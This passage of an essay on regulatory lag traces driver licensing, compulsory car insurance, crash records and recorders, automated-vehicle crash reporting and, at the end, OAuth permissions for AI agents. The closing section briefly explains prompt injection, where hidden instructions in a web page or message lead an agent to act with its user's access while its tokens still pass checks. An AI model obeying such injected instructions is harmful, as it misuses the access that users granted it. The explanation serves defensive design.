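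Vehicle-years measure exposure, not harm. They don't account for how far or how dangerously each car was driven, and some unlicensed drivers drove well. They do show why a delay of a given length matters more when a technology is spreading quickly.

### Why testing came last

Registering cars was cheap. A state needed a clerk, a ledger and a supply of plates, and the fees covered the cost and often helped pay for roads. Issuing licences by post required much the same. Testing drivers required examiners within reach of every applicant, an agreed standard and a way to handle people who had been driving for years, and it meant telling some voters that they could not drive.

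The Paris police were requiring a certificate of competence from drivers in 1893, and Flink says such certificates were common in Europe when American motorists began asking for them. A lack of knowledge about certificates therefore doesn't explain the American delay in requiring them.

From about 1905, motorists campaigned for a rule that all drivers pass an examination and get a licence. They gave safety as the reason, and they may also have preferred a rule aimed at bad drivers to lower speed limits for everyone. State governments were reluctant to take on the work. In Ogburn's study of workmen's compensation, the legislators also represented people who would have to pay. Motorists, by contrast, were asking for a test they would have to take themselves, yet most states took decades to require one.

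The American Automobile Association and the car manufacturers also tried to get a national law. They introduced several bills in Congress from 1905, but all died in committee because legislators doubted that federal regulation was necessary or constitutional. Each state therefore decided for itself, which Ogburn would have called a mechanical obstacle. One state's delay also affected other states, because states generally let each other's residents drive on their roads. Indiana examined its own drivers from 1929, but neighbouring Illinois did not examine its drivers until 1953, when it had almost 3 million vehicles.

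South Dakota, Wyoming and Alaska may have been late because they were thinly populated, and an examiner might have had to travel a long way to test a few people. That does not explain the late dates in Illinois or in Ohio, which had 1.8 million vehicles in 1936, when it first licensed and examined drivers.

### The Uniform Vehicle Code

By the 1920s a driver who crossed a state line could face different rules on speed, right of way and licences. In 1924 Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called a National Conference on Street and Highway Safety. In 1926 the conference approved a Uniform Vehicle Code, a set of model acts on registration, car theft, driver licences and the rules of the road. The code had no force in a state until the legislature passed it, and legislatures could change any part of it.

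When the conference approved the code, at most 18 jurisdictions licensed drivers and 12 examined them. By the end of 1939, the figures were 46 and 35. The code probably helped, since legislatures could start from a finished text. But traffic deaths were rising for much of this time, and states could also copy their neighbours, so the dates alone can't show how much of the change the code caused.

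States had similar laws but no shared system. A driver who lost a licence in one state could apply for one in another, where officials might not know about the loss. In 1958 Congress passed a resolution allowing states to make traffic safety agreements with one another. Under one of these, the Driver License Compact, states exchange records of violations and aim to limit each person to one licence. *Driver License Administration Requirements and Fees* (Teets, 1996) reports that 45 states and the District of Columbia were members, but that people with several licences could often still avoid the consequences of their offences.

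By then, states could also consult the National Driver Register, a computer index of people whose licences a state had revoked, suspended or refused. It held records on about 24 million drivers. State officials sent it some 127,000 inquiries a day about people applying for licences, and about 3 per cent matched a record. For a driver's full history, the register referred officials to the state that held it. A ban in one state could now keep a driver from getting a licence in another, as long as the first state reported it, and some states reported more fully than others.

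Some states were also late to limit licences by type of vehicle. Under a classified licence, drivers must show they can handle a particular kind of vehicle, so passing a test in a small car does not entitle them to drive a heavy truck. Teets says this became law in every state with the Commercial Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1986, 83 years after the first licence laws.

States checked new drivers far more thoroughly than experienced ones. In 1996 a licence usually lasted four years. Most states tested eyesight again at renewal, but none routinely retested knowledge of the law. Only Utah routinely required another driving test, and only for people who renewed at an examination station. States relied mainly on penalties to deal with drivers who became dangerous after passing.

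### How long the lag was

Motorists were asking for licences and tests by 1905, when the country had only 79,000 vehicles, but as Ogburn warned, a proposal does not prove that a rule is overdue. By 1916 there were 3.6 million vehicles, and the case for knowing who was driving them was much stronger. A reasonable range for point a is therefore 1905 to 1916.

Point b depends on how many states must have a rule before it counts as in general force. Forty-six of the 51 jurisdictions had a licence law by 1939, and the same number required a driving test by 1951. If 46 is the threshold, licences lagged by 23 to 34 years and tests by 35 to 46. With the median adoption years instead, the lags are 15 to 26 years for licences and 21 to 32 for tests. Registration was much quicker. It was compulsory in most states by 1910, less than a decade after New York's law and before the country had half a million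 vehicles.

The lag for tests is also the most open to argument. Deaths per mile were falling in the 1920s while most vehicles were in states that didn't require a driving test. Tests might have made the rate fall faster, but the dates of the laws can't show whether they would have. Someone who thinks early driving tests did little good would conclude that the lag was shorter or didn't exist.

### Britain's rules for road locomotives

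In Britain, strict rules for powered road vehicles came before the car. The Locomotive Act of 1865 applied to road steam engines, which were heavy and frightened horses. It limited them to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, down from 10 and 5 under an act of 1861. Each engine needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. In 1878 Parliament dropped the national requirement for a flag, but somebody still had to walk at least 20 yards ahead.

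Karl Benz patented his petrol car in Germany in 1886, and a few cars had reached Britain by 1895. The law treated them as locomotives and limited them to 4 miles an hour, so the 54 miles from London to Brighton would have taken more than 13 hours. In 1896 Parliament exempted vehicles under 3 tons from having someone walk ahead and raised their speed limit to 14 miles an hour. Officials reduced the limit to 12, at which the same journey would take four and a half hours.

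Parliament wrote the 1865 rules for the steam engines already on the roads, and they covered cars only because their wording was broad. This is still a lag by Ogburn's definition, since the rules suited cars worse than they had suited steam engines. But the rules were too strict for cars, so adjustment meant loosening them. Parliament did this about ten years after Benz's patent, and a year or two after cars arrived in Britain, when very few people owned one.

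British motorists could at first drive for several years without a licence. The Motor Car Act of 1903 required number plates and driver licences from the beginning of 1904, but drivers could get a licence without a test. Tests became compulsory in June 1935, and only for people who had started driving since April 1934. Britain took 31 years to get from licences to tests, longer than all but one of the American states, even though it had a single national legislature. The division of power among the states can explain why American dates vary so much, but it can't be the main reason that testing came so long after licensing.

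## Crash liability and compulsory car insurance

Driving tests may prevent some crashes, but they don't compensate people hit by licensed drivers. American courts already had a rule for deciding fault when the first cars appeared. Whether victims were paid depended mostly on insurance, which most states took about half a century or longer to require.

### Old rules of fault

Under the law of negligence, an injured person could recover damages by showing that someone had failed to take reasonable care and so caused the injury. The rule applied to any kind of vehicle. Ranney (2022) writes in *Exploring the Fault Lines*, a history of American accident law, that lawmakers had "little difficulty" fitting cars into negligence law. They could also borrow from older laws that required trains to observe speed limits and sound whistles or bells. Car cases reached the courts shortly after 1900. In Ranney's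 survey of five state supreme courts, they made up more than half of all civil injury and damage cases by 1960.

"Reasonable care" is a vague standard, but legislatures soon made it more specific. Connecticut set speed limits for cars in 1901, and nearly all states passed basic rules of the road over the next fifteen years. In some states a driver who broke a safety rule was automatically negligent, while in others the breach was only evidence for a jury to consider.

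Crash victims may not have sued often at first. Graham (2012), in *Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that a new technology may produce few claims for a long time because injured people and their lawyers don't know whether they have a case or how likely they are to win compensation. Those who did sue could lose because of their own carelessness, a defence that employers had also used against injured workers.

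From about 1912, some courts stretched the rules by treating family members as the car owner's agents, so that a victim could sue a father for his son's driving. A Tennessee judge defended this in 1918 partly by arguing that the driver might have no money. Nearly half the states rejected the idea, and nearly all refused to class cars as dangerous instruments, a classification that would have made drivers liable almost regardless of how carefully they drove.

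### MacPherson's wheel

Existing law was less helpful to people injured by a badly made car. Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer and was thrown out when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and the car collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company. Cardozo (1916), writing for New York's highest court in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, said there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect and that Buick had not made one.

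The obstacle was privity, a rule that a buyer could normally sue only the business that had sold him the product. MacPherson's contract was with the dealer. In the leading case, decided in England in 1842, the judge, Lord Abinger, feared "absurd and outrageous consequences" if people outside a contract could sue. The rule made sense when people bought most goods directly from local craftsmen, but by 1900 manufacturers were advertising to customers they never met and selling through dealers.

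American courts had been making exceptions since 1852, when a New York court let a woman sue a drug maker that had labelled belladonna, a poison, as dandelion extract. They later added exceptions for food, lamp oil and construction equipment. Cardozo drew a general rule from these cases. If a product is reasonably certain to endanger life when negligently made, and the maker knows that people other than the first purchaser will use it without testing it again, the maker has a duty to make it carefully, even without a contract with the injured person. Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented, arguing that cars were not inherently dangerous in the way that earlier products, such as pressurised seltzer siphons, had been.

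Under *MacPherson*, buyers still had to prove that a manufacturer had been careless. Other states were also slow to adopt it. Minnesota's supreme court had dropped the privity requirement for negligent manufacturers in 1892, but by Ranney's account no other state supreme court relied on *MacPherson* to do so until 1927.

### Judgments that victims could not collect

A court can order a driver to pay, but the victim will collect little if the driver has no property and no insurance. *Two Roads Diverge for Civil Recourse Theory* (Robinette, 2013) says that insurers had sold liability policies for cars since the end of the nineteenth century, at first as part of their cover for horse-drawn carriages. These policies protected the savings of wealthy motorists. Owners with few savings had much less reason to buy one, although their victims needed the money just as much. An insurance bureau estimated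 that only 27.3 per cent of American motor vehicles had liability cover in 1929.

Connecticut passed the first financial responsibility law in 1925. It applied only to drivers who had failed to pay a court judgment after a crash or had committed a serious driving offence. They had to prove that they could pay for any future accident, usually by buying insurance, or lose their licence or registration. Seventeen or eighteen states had such laws by 1932.

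Supporters of safety-responsibility laws thought it unfair to burden careful drivers because of a reckless minority. *Motor Vehicle Safety-Responsibility Legislation*, a paper for the Casualty Actuarial Society, said that nobody could pick out the dangerous or insolvent drivers in advance, but that such drivers would gradually identify themselves under these laws.

Financial responsibility laws applied to drivers only after they had injured someone, so they did nothing for that first victim, and critics called them "first-bite" laws. *A Survey of Financial Responsibility Laws and Compensation of Traffic Victims* (Timm, 1968) describes another weakness. The process often began with an unpaid court judgment, but victims had little reason to spend money suing a driver who could not pay. The law could therefore miss the very drivers it was meant to reach. Even a tiny settlement kept it from applying.

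New Hampshire tried to fix this in 1937 with a law requiring anyone involved in a crash above a certain level of damage to show that he could pay for that crash. This gave drivers a stronger reason to insure beforehand, and by 1968 every state except Massachusetts had a similar requirement. But the most a driver with no money could lose was his licence, which left the victim unpaid.

### Massachusetts makes insurance compulsory

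Massachusetts legislators considered bills for compulsory insurance in 1919, and officials recommended a law the following year. A later commission preferred to give victims a claim on the car that had hit them, but the legislature rejected that too. In 1925 it passed a compulsory insurance law, which took effect on 1 January 1927.

Blanchard's *Compulsory Motor Vehicle Liability Insurance in Massachusetts* explains that the state would not register a car without an insurer's certificate, so officials could enforce the insurance requirement through the registration system they already ran. The policy had to cover injuries to other people up to $5,000 for one person and $10,000 for one accident. Under an ordinary policy, the insurer could refuse to pay if the owner had lied on the application or broken the policy's terms. Under the compulsory policy, the insurer still had to pay the victim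 and could then try to recover the money from the owner.

To price this cover, insurers had to estimate the number of claims per car and the average cost of a claim. They multiplied the two to get the expected cost of claims, then added expenses and profit. For 1936, claims accounted for 64 per cent of the Massachusetts premium. Estimates for a particular town or type of car require records of many cars over several years. When insurance is voluntary, the records cover only people who chose to buy it, and each company may see only its own customers.

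Blanchard says there was "little basis" for calculating rates in the first two years. Insurers set up a joint bureau to pool their data. In 1927, insurance for a car in the cheapest class cost $31 in both Chelsea and Arlington, which are near Boston. By 1932, once the pooled data had shown a difference between the two places, it cost $90 in Chelsea and $37 in Arlington.

Politics also affected the rates. The state insurance commissioner set them, and the 1927 level was about 17 per cent below that of 1926. One commissioner resigned because the governor wanted lower rates than the commissioner thought correct. Over the first nine years, claims cost insurers $137 million, 13 per cent more than the rates had allowed for.

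### Why insurers resisted

Many insurers opposed compulsory car insurance, even though it would force people to buy their product. Lewis, in *The Merits of the Automobile Accident Compensation Plan*, thought the main reason was fear that the state would start selling insurance itself. He was a Philadelphia lawyer who favoured compulsion, but he accepted that Massachusetts had treated the companies unfairly on rates. Insurers there also had to take drivers they would have refused, because a state board could overrule them.

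The opposition came mainly from stock companies, which are owned by shareholders. Mutual companies, owned by their policyholders, had lower expenses and could often operate on the same premiums. The largest mutual in the Massachusetts scheme regularly returned 20 per cent to its customers.

Another objection was that insured drivers would take more risks and victims would invent or exaggerate injuries. Between 1927 and 1933, the number of claims per car rose by 38.9 per cent in Massachusetts and by 8.9 per cent in ten other states. But the average cost of a claim fell by 13.9 per cent in Massachusetts and rose by 9.9 per cent in the other states. Together, these changes imply that claim costs per car rose by about 20 per cent in both places. Compulsory insurance probably did bring in many more small claims, some of them fraudulent, but these figures don't show that it made the average car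 more expensive to insure. Lewis knew of no reliable statistics on whether such laws changed the number of accidents.

*Financial Responsibility of Automobile Drivers*, another paper for the actuaries' society, recounts that in 1924 Hoover's safety conference, which later produced the Uniform Vehicle Code, rejected compulsory insurance as a safety measure and recommended driver licences instead. That was a reasonable approach to preventing accidents, but it didn't settle how to compensate people injured by licensed drivers. According to Timm, insurers vigorously promoted financial responsibility laws to head off compulsory insurance. The second state to make insurance compulsory did so about thirty years after Massachusetts.

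### What the Columbia study found

In 1932 a committee of lawyers and judges working under Columbia University published a study of what happened to crash victims. Lewis directed the study and the Rockefeller Foundation paid for it. Investigators studied about 8,800 accidents in places including New York, San Francisco and Muncie, Indiana, according to Dougherty's *Review of the Report of the Committee to Study Compensation*. They took cases from public records and collected details of what the victims had lost and received. The table gives the share of cases in each group.

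| Result of the crash | Some payment, driver insured | Some payment, driver uninsured | Losses covered, driver insured | Losses covered, driver uninsured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary disability | 86% | 27% | 69% | 11% |
| Permanent disability | 96% | 21% | 63% | 5% |
| Death | 88% | 17% | 77% | 7% |

The last two columns overstate how fully losses were covered. For deaths, the investigators counted only medical and funeral costs as losses, so a family could appear in the "covered" column after losing its only wage. For permanent disability, they counted only medical costs and the wages lost up to the date of the investigation. In one group of 129 fatal cases, uninsured drivers paid an average of $80 towards costs of about $600.

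Some groups were small (only 90 closed cases of permanent disability involved uninsured drivers), and Lewis acknowledged that the data came from few places and were partly inaccurate. Uninsured drivers also tended to be poorer, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of insurance alone. But the gap is too large for these problems to explain all of it. Massachusetts provides a check because every driver there had to insure. Insurers paid nothing in only 8 per cent of 1,749 cases from Boston and Worcester.

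The national position was much worse. If insured vehicles had caused deaths in proportion to their numbers in 1929, only about 36 per cent of bereaved families would have received anything at these rates. Financial responsibility laws could do little about this because, by the committee's estimate, they affected under 1 per cent of drivers.

The committee supported compulsory insurance but wanted to go further and pay victims regardless of who was at fault, as workmen's compensation did. Its estimates of the cost ranged from slightly less than Massachusetts drivers already paid to 61 per cent more, depending on how generous the benefits were. In 1938 New York's legislature considered a bill based on the plan, but it failed, and no state adopted the plan. Ranney thinks the main obstacle was that car owners, unlike employers paying for workmen's compensation, could not pass the cost on to customers.

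### Britain, New York and North Carolina

Britain made car insurance compulsory sooner than most American states. The Road Traffic Act of 1930 required drivers to insure against injuring other people from 1931, four years before driving tests became compulsory. Insurers could still set their own prices, which avoided the annual fights over rates that Massachusetts had. The requirement didn't help people hit by uninsured drivers, and in 1946 the insurance industry set up the Motor Insurers' Bureau to pay them.

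New York passed a compulsory insurance law in 1956 and North Carolina in 1957, but in 1968 they and Massachusetts were still the only US states with such a law. Voluntary cover had grown a great deal, however. By one estimate that Timm cites, in 22 states at least 80 per cent of vehicles were insured in 1950, and estimates from the 1960s put the national figure at about 83 to 85 per cent. The threat of losing a licence probably persuaded many drivers to insure, although rising incomes and car loans may also have helped.

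### No-fault insurance

Even with insurance, a victim might have to prove fault and wait for payment. In the Columbia study, a third of the permanent disability and fatal cases had not settled within a year. In 1965 the law professors Robert Keeton and Jeffrey O'Connell proposed that each driver's own insurer should pay for basic losses such as medical bills and lost wages, no matter who caused the crash. In return, people with less serious injuries would give up the right to sue.

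A U.S. Senate committee heard around 1970 that the existing system compensated fewer than half of seriously injured victims, while people with small claims received more than four times their out-of-pocket losses. Massachusetts passed the first state no-fault law in 1970. Other states followed, but no-fault insurance never became widespread. Robinette counted twelve jurisdictions with some form of it in 2013.

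Insurers had already made fault less important in practice by often settling doubtful claims for part of their value, because trials were expensive and their results uncertain. Robinette cites 1970 research that found most claimants with provable financial losses recovered something, even in states where their own carelessness should have left them with nothing.

### Drivers without insurance today

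Forty-nine states and the District of Columbia now require drivers to carry insurance or provide an equivalent guarantee. New Hampshire still relies on a financial responsibility law. Virginia let owners pay a fee and drive uninsured until 2024. PropertyCasualty360's *Effective in All States* (2016) reports that some states make insurers report cancellations to find people who cancel a policy after registering a car, while others check a sample of registrations.

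The Insurance Research Council, an industry body, estimated that about one driver in seven was still uninsured in 2023. The Senate committee heard that the share might be as high as 15 per cent around 1970, when only a few states had compulsory insurance. The two estimates used different methods, and the share might be higher today without the laws, but the similarity gives little reason to think that a mandate alone solves the problem of uninsured driving.

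### Two lags of different lengths

For collisions between road users, points a and b almost coincide. Cars began to injure people in noticeable numbers shortly after 1900, and courts already had a rule for deciding who was to blame. Basic rules of the road were in place by about 1916. Manufacturers' liability took longer. If point a is roughly 1908, when there were nearly 200,000 vehicles, New York adjusted in eight years by dropping the privity requirement, but no other state supreme court relied on its decision until at least 19 years after point a.

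The need for a reliable way to pay crash victims arose sometime between 1916, when people were already proposing no-fault compensation, and 1920, when cars killed about 12,500 Americans. Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, a lag of 7 to 11 years. The national lag depends on what counts as adjustment. If it is enough that most vehicles were insured, the adjustment came between about 1950 and 1965, a lag of 30 to 49 years. If the law must require insurance, the lag was longer than 48 years, since only three states required it by 1968.

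The lag on fault also looks short only if one accepts fault as the right test. Lewis thought many crashes came from momentary forgetfulness that no driver could always avoid, and that blaming one person for the whole loss made little sense. On that view, negligence law was out of date by the 1920s, and most states have still not replaced it.

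## Crash statistics and recorders in cars

Courts can't assign fault, and insurers can't price policies, without knowing what happens in crashes. For most of the twentieth century, they relied on witnesses, police reports and the wreckage. The United States had no detailed national file of fatal crashes until 1975, and recorders in cars became common even later.

### Counting the dead

The first national counts of crash deaths came from death certificates. In 1900 the Census Bureau collected them from only ten states, the District of Columbia and some cities, and it did not cover every state until Texas joined in 1933. Earlier national totals, including about 12,500 deaths for 1920, therefore depend partly on estimates. The National Safety Council, a private body founded in 1913, also compiled figures that states sent in voluntarily, according to the website AI Analytics. These sources showed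 roughly how many people died, but a death certificate did not give the car's speed, the layout of the junction or the driver's record.

Police reports contained more of this information, but each state had its own form, and officers usually arrived after the crash. In 1966 Congress made crash records part of the safety programmes it expected states to run. The agency that became NHTSA was created around the same time.

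NHTSA's national file covers every crash on a public road in which someone dies within 30 days, according to its *Fatality Analysis Reporting System*. NHTSA says state employees build each entry from police reports and the state's licence, registration, highway and death records. The file therefore depended on number plates and driver licences. NHTSA began a national sample of police reports on less serious crashes in 1988, according to its *Traffic Safety Facts*.

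If the need for national figures arose between 1916 and 1920, complete death counts came 13 to 17 years later and the detailed file 55 to 59 years later. By 1975 the country had about 133 million vehicles. Computers made the file much cheaper to run, but they can't explain the whole delay, because the Columbia committee had studied crash victims without them. Before 1966, no federal agency had the job of finding out why cars crashed.

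### What investigators could not establish

Even for a careful police report, investigators had to infer what the car was doing before the impact, often starting with the skid marks. If a car skids to a stop on a level road, its speed at the start of the skid is √(2μgd), where μ is the friction between tires and road, g is the acceleration due to gravity and d is the length of the skid. A 100-foot skid implies about 39 miles an hour if μ is 0.5 and about 49 if it is 0.8. If the car hit something before it stopped, the investigator also had to estimate the remaining speed from the damage. A driver who never braked might leave no marks.

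In November 2011 Timothy Murray, the lieutenant governor of Massachusetts, wrecked a government car on an interstate highway in the state. He said that he had been wearing a seat belt, had not been speeding and had probably hit ice. The car's recorder showed that it had reached 108 miles an hour and that his belt was unfastened. The police concluded that he had probably fallen asleep, but they had to infer this because the recorder did not measure whether he was awake.

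### How a recorder works

An event data recorder is usually part of the computer that controls the airbags, which already measures sudden changes in speed. While the car is moving, the recorder keeps the last few seconds of data in temporary memory, continually overwriting the old data with new. In a crash, it copies those last few seconds of data, along with measurements from the impact, into permanent memory. It may need reserve power to finish if the crash cuts off the car's electricity.

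Under the American rule, a recording can be triggered when an airbag or another safety device that cannot be reset fires, or when the car's forward speed changes by at least 8 kilometres an hour (5 miles an hour) within 150 milliseconds. A light scrape or a collision with a pedestrian, who weighs far less than the car, may therefore leave no record. The stored data include speed, accelerator position, braking, the driver's seat belt and the timing of the airbags. The rule does not require sound, video or location.

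General Motors was storing some airbag data in the 1970s, but outside investigators could do little with recorders until a commercial tool for reading them went on sale in 2000. Each manufacturer still chose what to store and in what form.

Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the recorder's data belong to the car's owner or, if the car is leased, to the person leasing it. Anyone else generally needs that person's consent or a court order, with exceptions for federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and research that does not identify the owner. In comments to NHTSA, a group from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers warned that someone with access to the car's diagnostic port could still copy or delete the data.

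### Standard recorders in America, compulsory ones in Europe

NHTSA issued its recorder rule, 49 CFR Part 563, in August 2006, and it applied to cars built from September 2012. The rule standardises what data a recorder stores, what format it uses and how well the data must survive a crash, but it covers only cars whose makers choose to fit one. NHTSA proposed making recorders compulsory in 2012 and dropped the proposal in 2019 because nearly all new cars already had them. By one estimate in NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), more than 99 per cent of vehicles now have one.

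The 2006 rule required five seconds of data from before a crash, with two readings a second. A car at 60 miles an hour covers 440 feet in that time. NHTSA's research found that five seconds was often too short to show what drivers did before crashing at junctions or running off the road. In December 2015 Congress told the agency to study the question and set a suitable period. The resulting rule, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), requires 20 seconds of data at ten readings a second. That gives about 200 readings of each item instead of 10, and covers a third of a mile at the same speed.

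Manufacturers originally had to comply from September 2027. They objected that they would need more memory and larger power reserves, and that changing these partway through a model's life would be expensive. In May 2026 NHTSA gave them more time. A quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles must comply from September 2028, and the share rises each year to 100 per cent in September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032. NHTSA estimates that the delay will save the industry between $36 million and $90 million.

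The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety opposed the delay, arguing that the change needed only minor software work and a little more memory. The manufacturers' trade association warned that the 2027 deadline might lead some companies to disable their recorders, which would be legal because the rule does not require cars to have one. This limits how much NHTSA can demand, even though almost every new car has a recorder. If manufacturers keep to the new schedule, the change will be complete almost 16 years after the act of Congress.

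A 2019 European Union regulation made recorders compulsory in new models of car and van from July 2022 and in all new cars and vans from July 2024. Owners cannot switch them off. The regulation lets national authorities use the data for accident research, in a form that does not identify the car or its owner. The European recorder is therefore designed mainly for research. American law leaves recorders optional and lets courts order access to the data in individual cases.

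It is fairer to measure this lag from 2000, when investigators could buy a tool to read crash recorders, than from the first cars, when nobody had a cheap way to record a crash. From 2000, standardisation took 12 years in the United States and a full mandate took 24 in Europe. As with car insurance, most American cars had recorders without a law requiring them.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

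In June 2021 NHTSA ordered manufacturers and operators of vehicles with automated driving systems or "Level 2" driver assistance to report crashes. Automated driving systems, such as those in driverless taxis, can do all the driving, at least under some conditions. Level 2 systems can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human driver must watch the road throughout.

A company has to report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. It must also report an alleged crash, such as one described in a customer complaint or a news story, before it has confirmed the facts. The table compares the terms in NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) with those in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). In both versions, serious crashes include those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or set off an airbag.

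| Term | June 2021 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First report of a serious crash | Within 1 day | Within 5 days |
| Crash after which a vehicle is towed | Serious for both technologies | Serious only for automated driving systems |
| Minor crash with an automated driving system | Monthly report of every crash | Monthly report, but with an exception for some crashes under $1,000 in which another vehicle hit the automated one |
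| Month with nothing to report | Company must confirm this | No report |
| Maximum penalty per violation per day | $22,992 | $27,874 |

NHTSA had practical reasons for relaxing the deadline. According to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet the original deadline, though the agency often took several days to follow up. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly after a particularly notable crash. The agency had a commercial aim too, as NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the changes would help manufacturers "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process" (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025). In 2021 Simshauser was general counsel of Motional, one of the companies that received the original order.

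The order remains in force and names 106 companies. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency decided in May 2026 to keep the order's current terms, sought approval to collect the reports for three more years and said it was planning a permanent regulation. It expects 9,574 reports and updates a year. It estimates that these will take companies 19,208 hours, at a labour cost of about $2.4 million, compared with 31,319 hours under the previous version.

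### What the reports can show

A crash report does not establish fault. In October 2026 Waymo reported a crash in Atlanta in which, by its account, a truck's trailer scraped one of its cars while the car was stationary. Waymo had to report the crash because a passenger went to hospital with alleged minor injuries. *The Machine Record*, a website that collects such cases, reproduces the report's text in *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

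Several crash reports together can reveal a pattern. In May 2026 NHTSA began investigating the automated driving company Avride after identifying 16 crashes in Texas. Some of the cars had changed lanes into the path of other vehicles or failed to stop for stationary ones. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles to update their software, according to The Machine Record. Three and a half months from investigation to recall is quick, though the reporting order may not be the only reason, since NHTSA also learns of crashes from complaints and the press.

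The data are much less useful for comparing companies. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Companies whose cars send back detailed data may also report more crashes because they hear about more of them. This is a particular problem for Level 2 systems, since most cars with these systems belong to private owners and some manufacturers learn of a crash only if the owner tells them.

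The public also sees less than NHTSA does. Companies can ask the agency to withhold the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions its system was designed for, and the description of the crash. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (November 2026) reported on three deadly crashes in the filings and questioned how much people could learn from the redacted records. The fact that a system was on does not establish that it caused the crash, and readers may need the withheld description to judge whether it did.

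In 2026, some commenters on the order wanted the reports independently verified. NHTSA refused, arguing that verification would delay the reports and that the agency could investigate further when necessary. That is reasonable for an early warning system, but it means the first account of a crash usually comes from a company with an interest in how the crash looks.

### Why reporting came early

NHTSA could issue the order without a new law because the 1966 safety act already allowed it to require "any person to file reports". The agency argued in the order that finding defects "does not and should not wait for injuries or deaths to occur". Federal rules on paperwork could have delayed the order, but the White House budget office approved the collection of reports one day after NHTSA asked, according to a later notice from NHTSA (2021). In the 1920s, no federal agency had the power to require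 such reports.

It also helped that NHTSA could serve the order on about a hundred manufacturers and operators by name, whereas a similar scheme for ordinary cars in 1920 would have involved millions of drivers. Many automated vehicles already recorded their journeys and sent the data to the company, so most of the evidence existed before the order. Since 2014, California had also required companies testing automated vehicles to report collisions, which gave NHTSA a working example.

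NHTSA can loosen this order quickly, just as it could issue it quickly. The agency amended the order three times in its first four years, and the current version expires in April 2028 unless the agency renews or replaces it. A permanent regulation would be slower to tighten or loosen.

Reporting was early only for automated driving systems, which in 2021 were still in testing and limited use, while Level 2 systems were already widely on sale. The first known American death in a car using Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, was in May 2016. An Uber test car with an automated driving system killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. If those deaths mark point a, the lags before the 2021 order were about five and three years, far shorter than the half-century or more that the country waited for its national file of fatal crashes.

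## Permissions for AI agents that use tools and accounts

States could require drivers to get licences because drivers needed the public roads. An AI agent usually needs no licence because it works through access that somebody already has. A user can give it a password, an API key, or a browser where they are already logged in. The service then treats the agent's actions as the user's, and the agent can do whatever the user could do. Someone who gives an agent access to find one email may also be letting it delete the whole mailbox.

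When an agent shares a user's password or session, the service can't tell the two apart, so it can't set tighter limits for the agent. API keys, which are passwords for software, often carry broad rights and stay valid until somebody cancels them. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, cites a survey in which only 21.9 per cent of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6 per cent ran them on shared API keys. The survey came from Gravitee, which sells software for managing such connections and so benefits if the problem looks large. But Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, a post for NIST, the American government's standards agency, describes similar habits and says many of the weaknesses in early agent systems have troubled identity management for decades.

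### How OAuth works

OAuth, a safer alternative to sharing passwords, existed long before these AI agents. The standard lets a person give one program limited access to an account on another service. Its first version appeared in 2007 and version 2.0 in 2012. An employee could use it to give a company's travel-booking agent limited access to their calendar without revealing their password.

1. The agent's software registers with the calendar's sign-in service and gets an identifier.
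2. The agent sends the employee to the sign-in page with a list of the permissions it wants, called scopes. One scope might cover reading the calendar and another changing it.
3. The employee signs in and approves the list. The agent never sees the password.
4. The sign-in service sends back a single-use code, which the agent exchanges for an access token, a string of characters that stands for the permission.
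5. The agent attaches the token to each request. The calendar service checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers what the agent is asking for.
6. When the token expires, often after about an hour, the agent may use a longer-lived "refresh" token to get a new one without asking the employee again.
7. The employee or the company can revoke the permission. The agent then gets no new tokens, though some services will accept an old one until it expires.

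This is much closer to a driver's licence than a shared password is. It names the program, limits what the program may do and for how long, and lets somebody revoke the permission. But it works only as well as the scopes people choose. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, quotes a Microsoft warning against granting "full mailbox access where read-only would do".

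### What a token does not express

A scope describes a kind of action on a kind of resource, but not the purpose of the task. If the employee asks the agent to arrange a trip to Oslo and lets it read the calendar and send email, the agent's token would also let it email the calendar to a stranger. The service would accept the request because the token is valid and the action is permitted. An extension to OAuth published in 2023 allows more detailed requests, such as one payment of a set amount to a named recipient. A service can check those details, but it still can't check whether an email helps to arrange the trip.

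The lack of a stated purpose in a token matters more for agents than for older software because agents take instructions from text. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or message, and the agent that reads them follows them with its user's access. The token remains valid, so every check on it still succeeds.

OAuth also works poorly when an agent passes work to a second agent. If the first agent shares its token, the second gets all the same rights, and the service may not detect it. A companion standard from 2020, token exchange, lets a sign-in service issue a new token that names both the user and the agent acting for them. The new token can also list earlier agents in the chain, but only for information. Under the standard, services must not base access decisions on those earlier agents.

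In a safe chain of agents, each agent's permissions would fall within those of the user or agent that delegated to it, so no agent could gain a power the user never granted. Otsuka and colleagues explain that services can't enforce this rule across companies because they have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions. For example, one service's permission to "read files" may cover folders that another's leaves out. They also found that by the third or fourth agent, no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised a particular action.

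OAuth's approval step is also designed for a user who is present. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards, has a method that sends the request to the user's phone, so an agent can ask for permission hours after the user has left. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this method can keep up with agents that act constantly. People who receive dozens of requests a day may also stop reading them.

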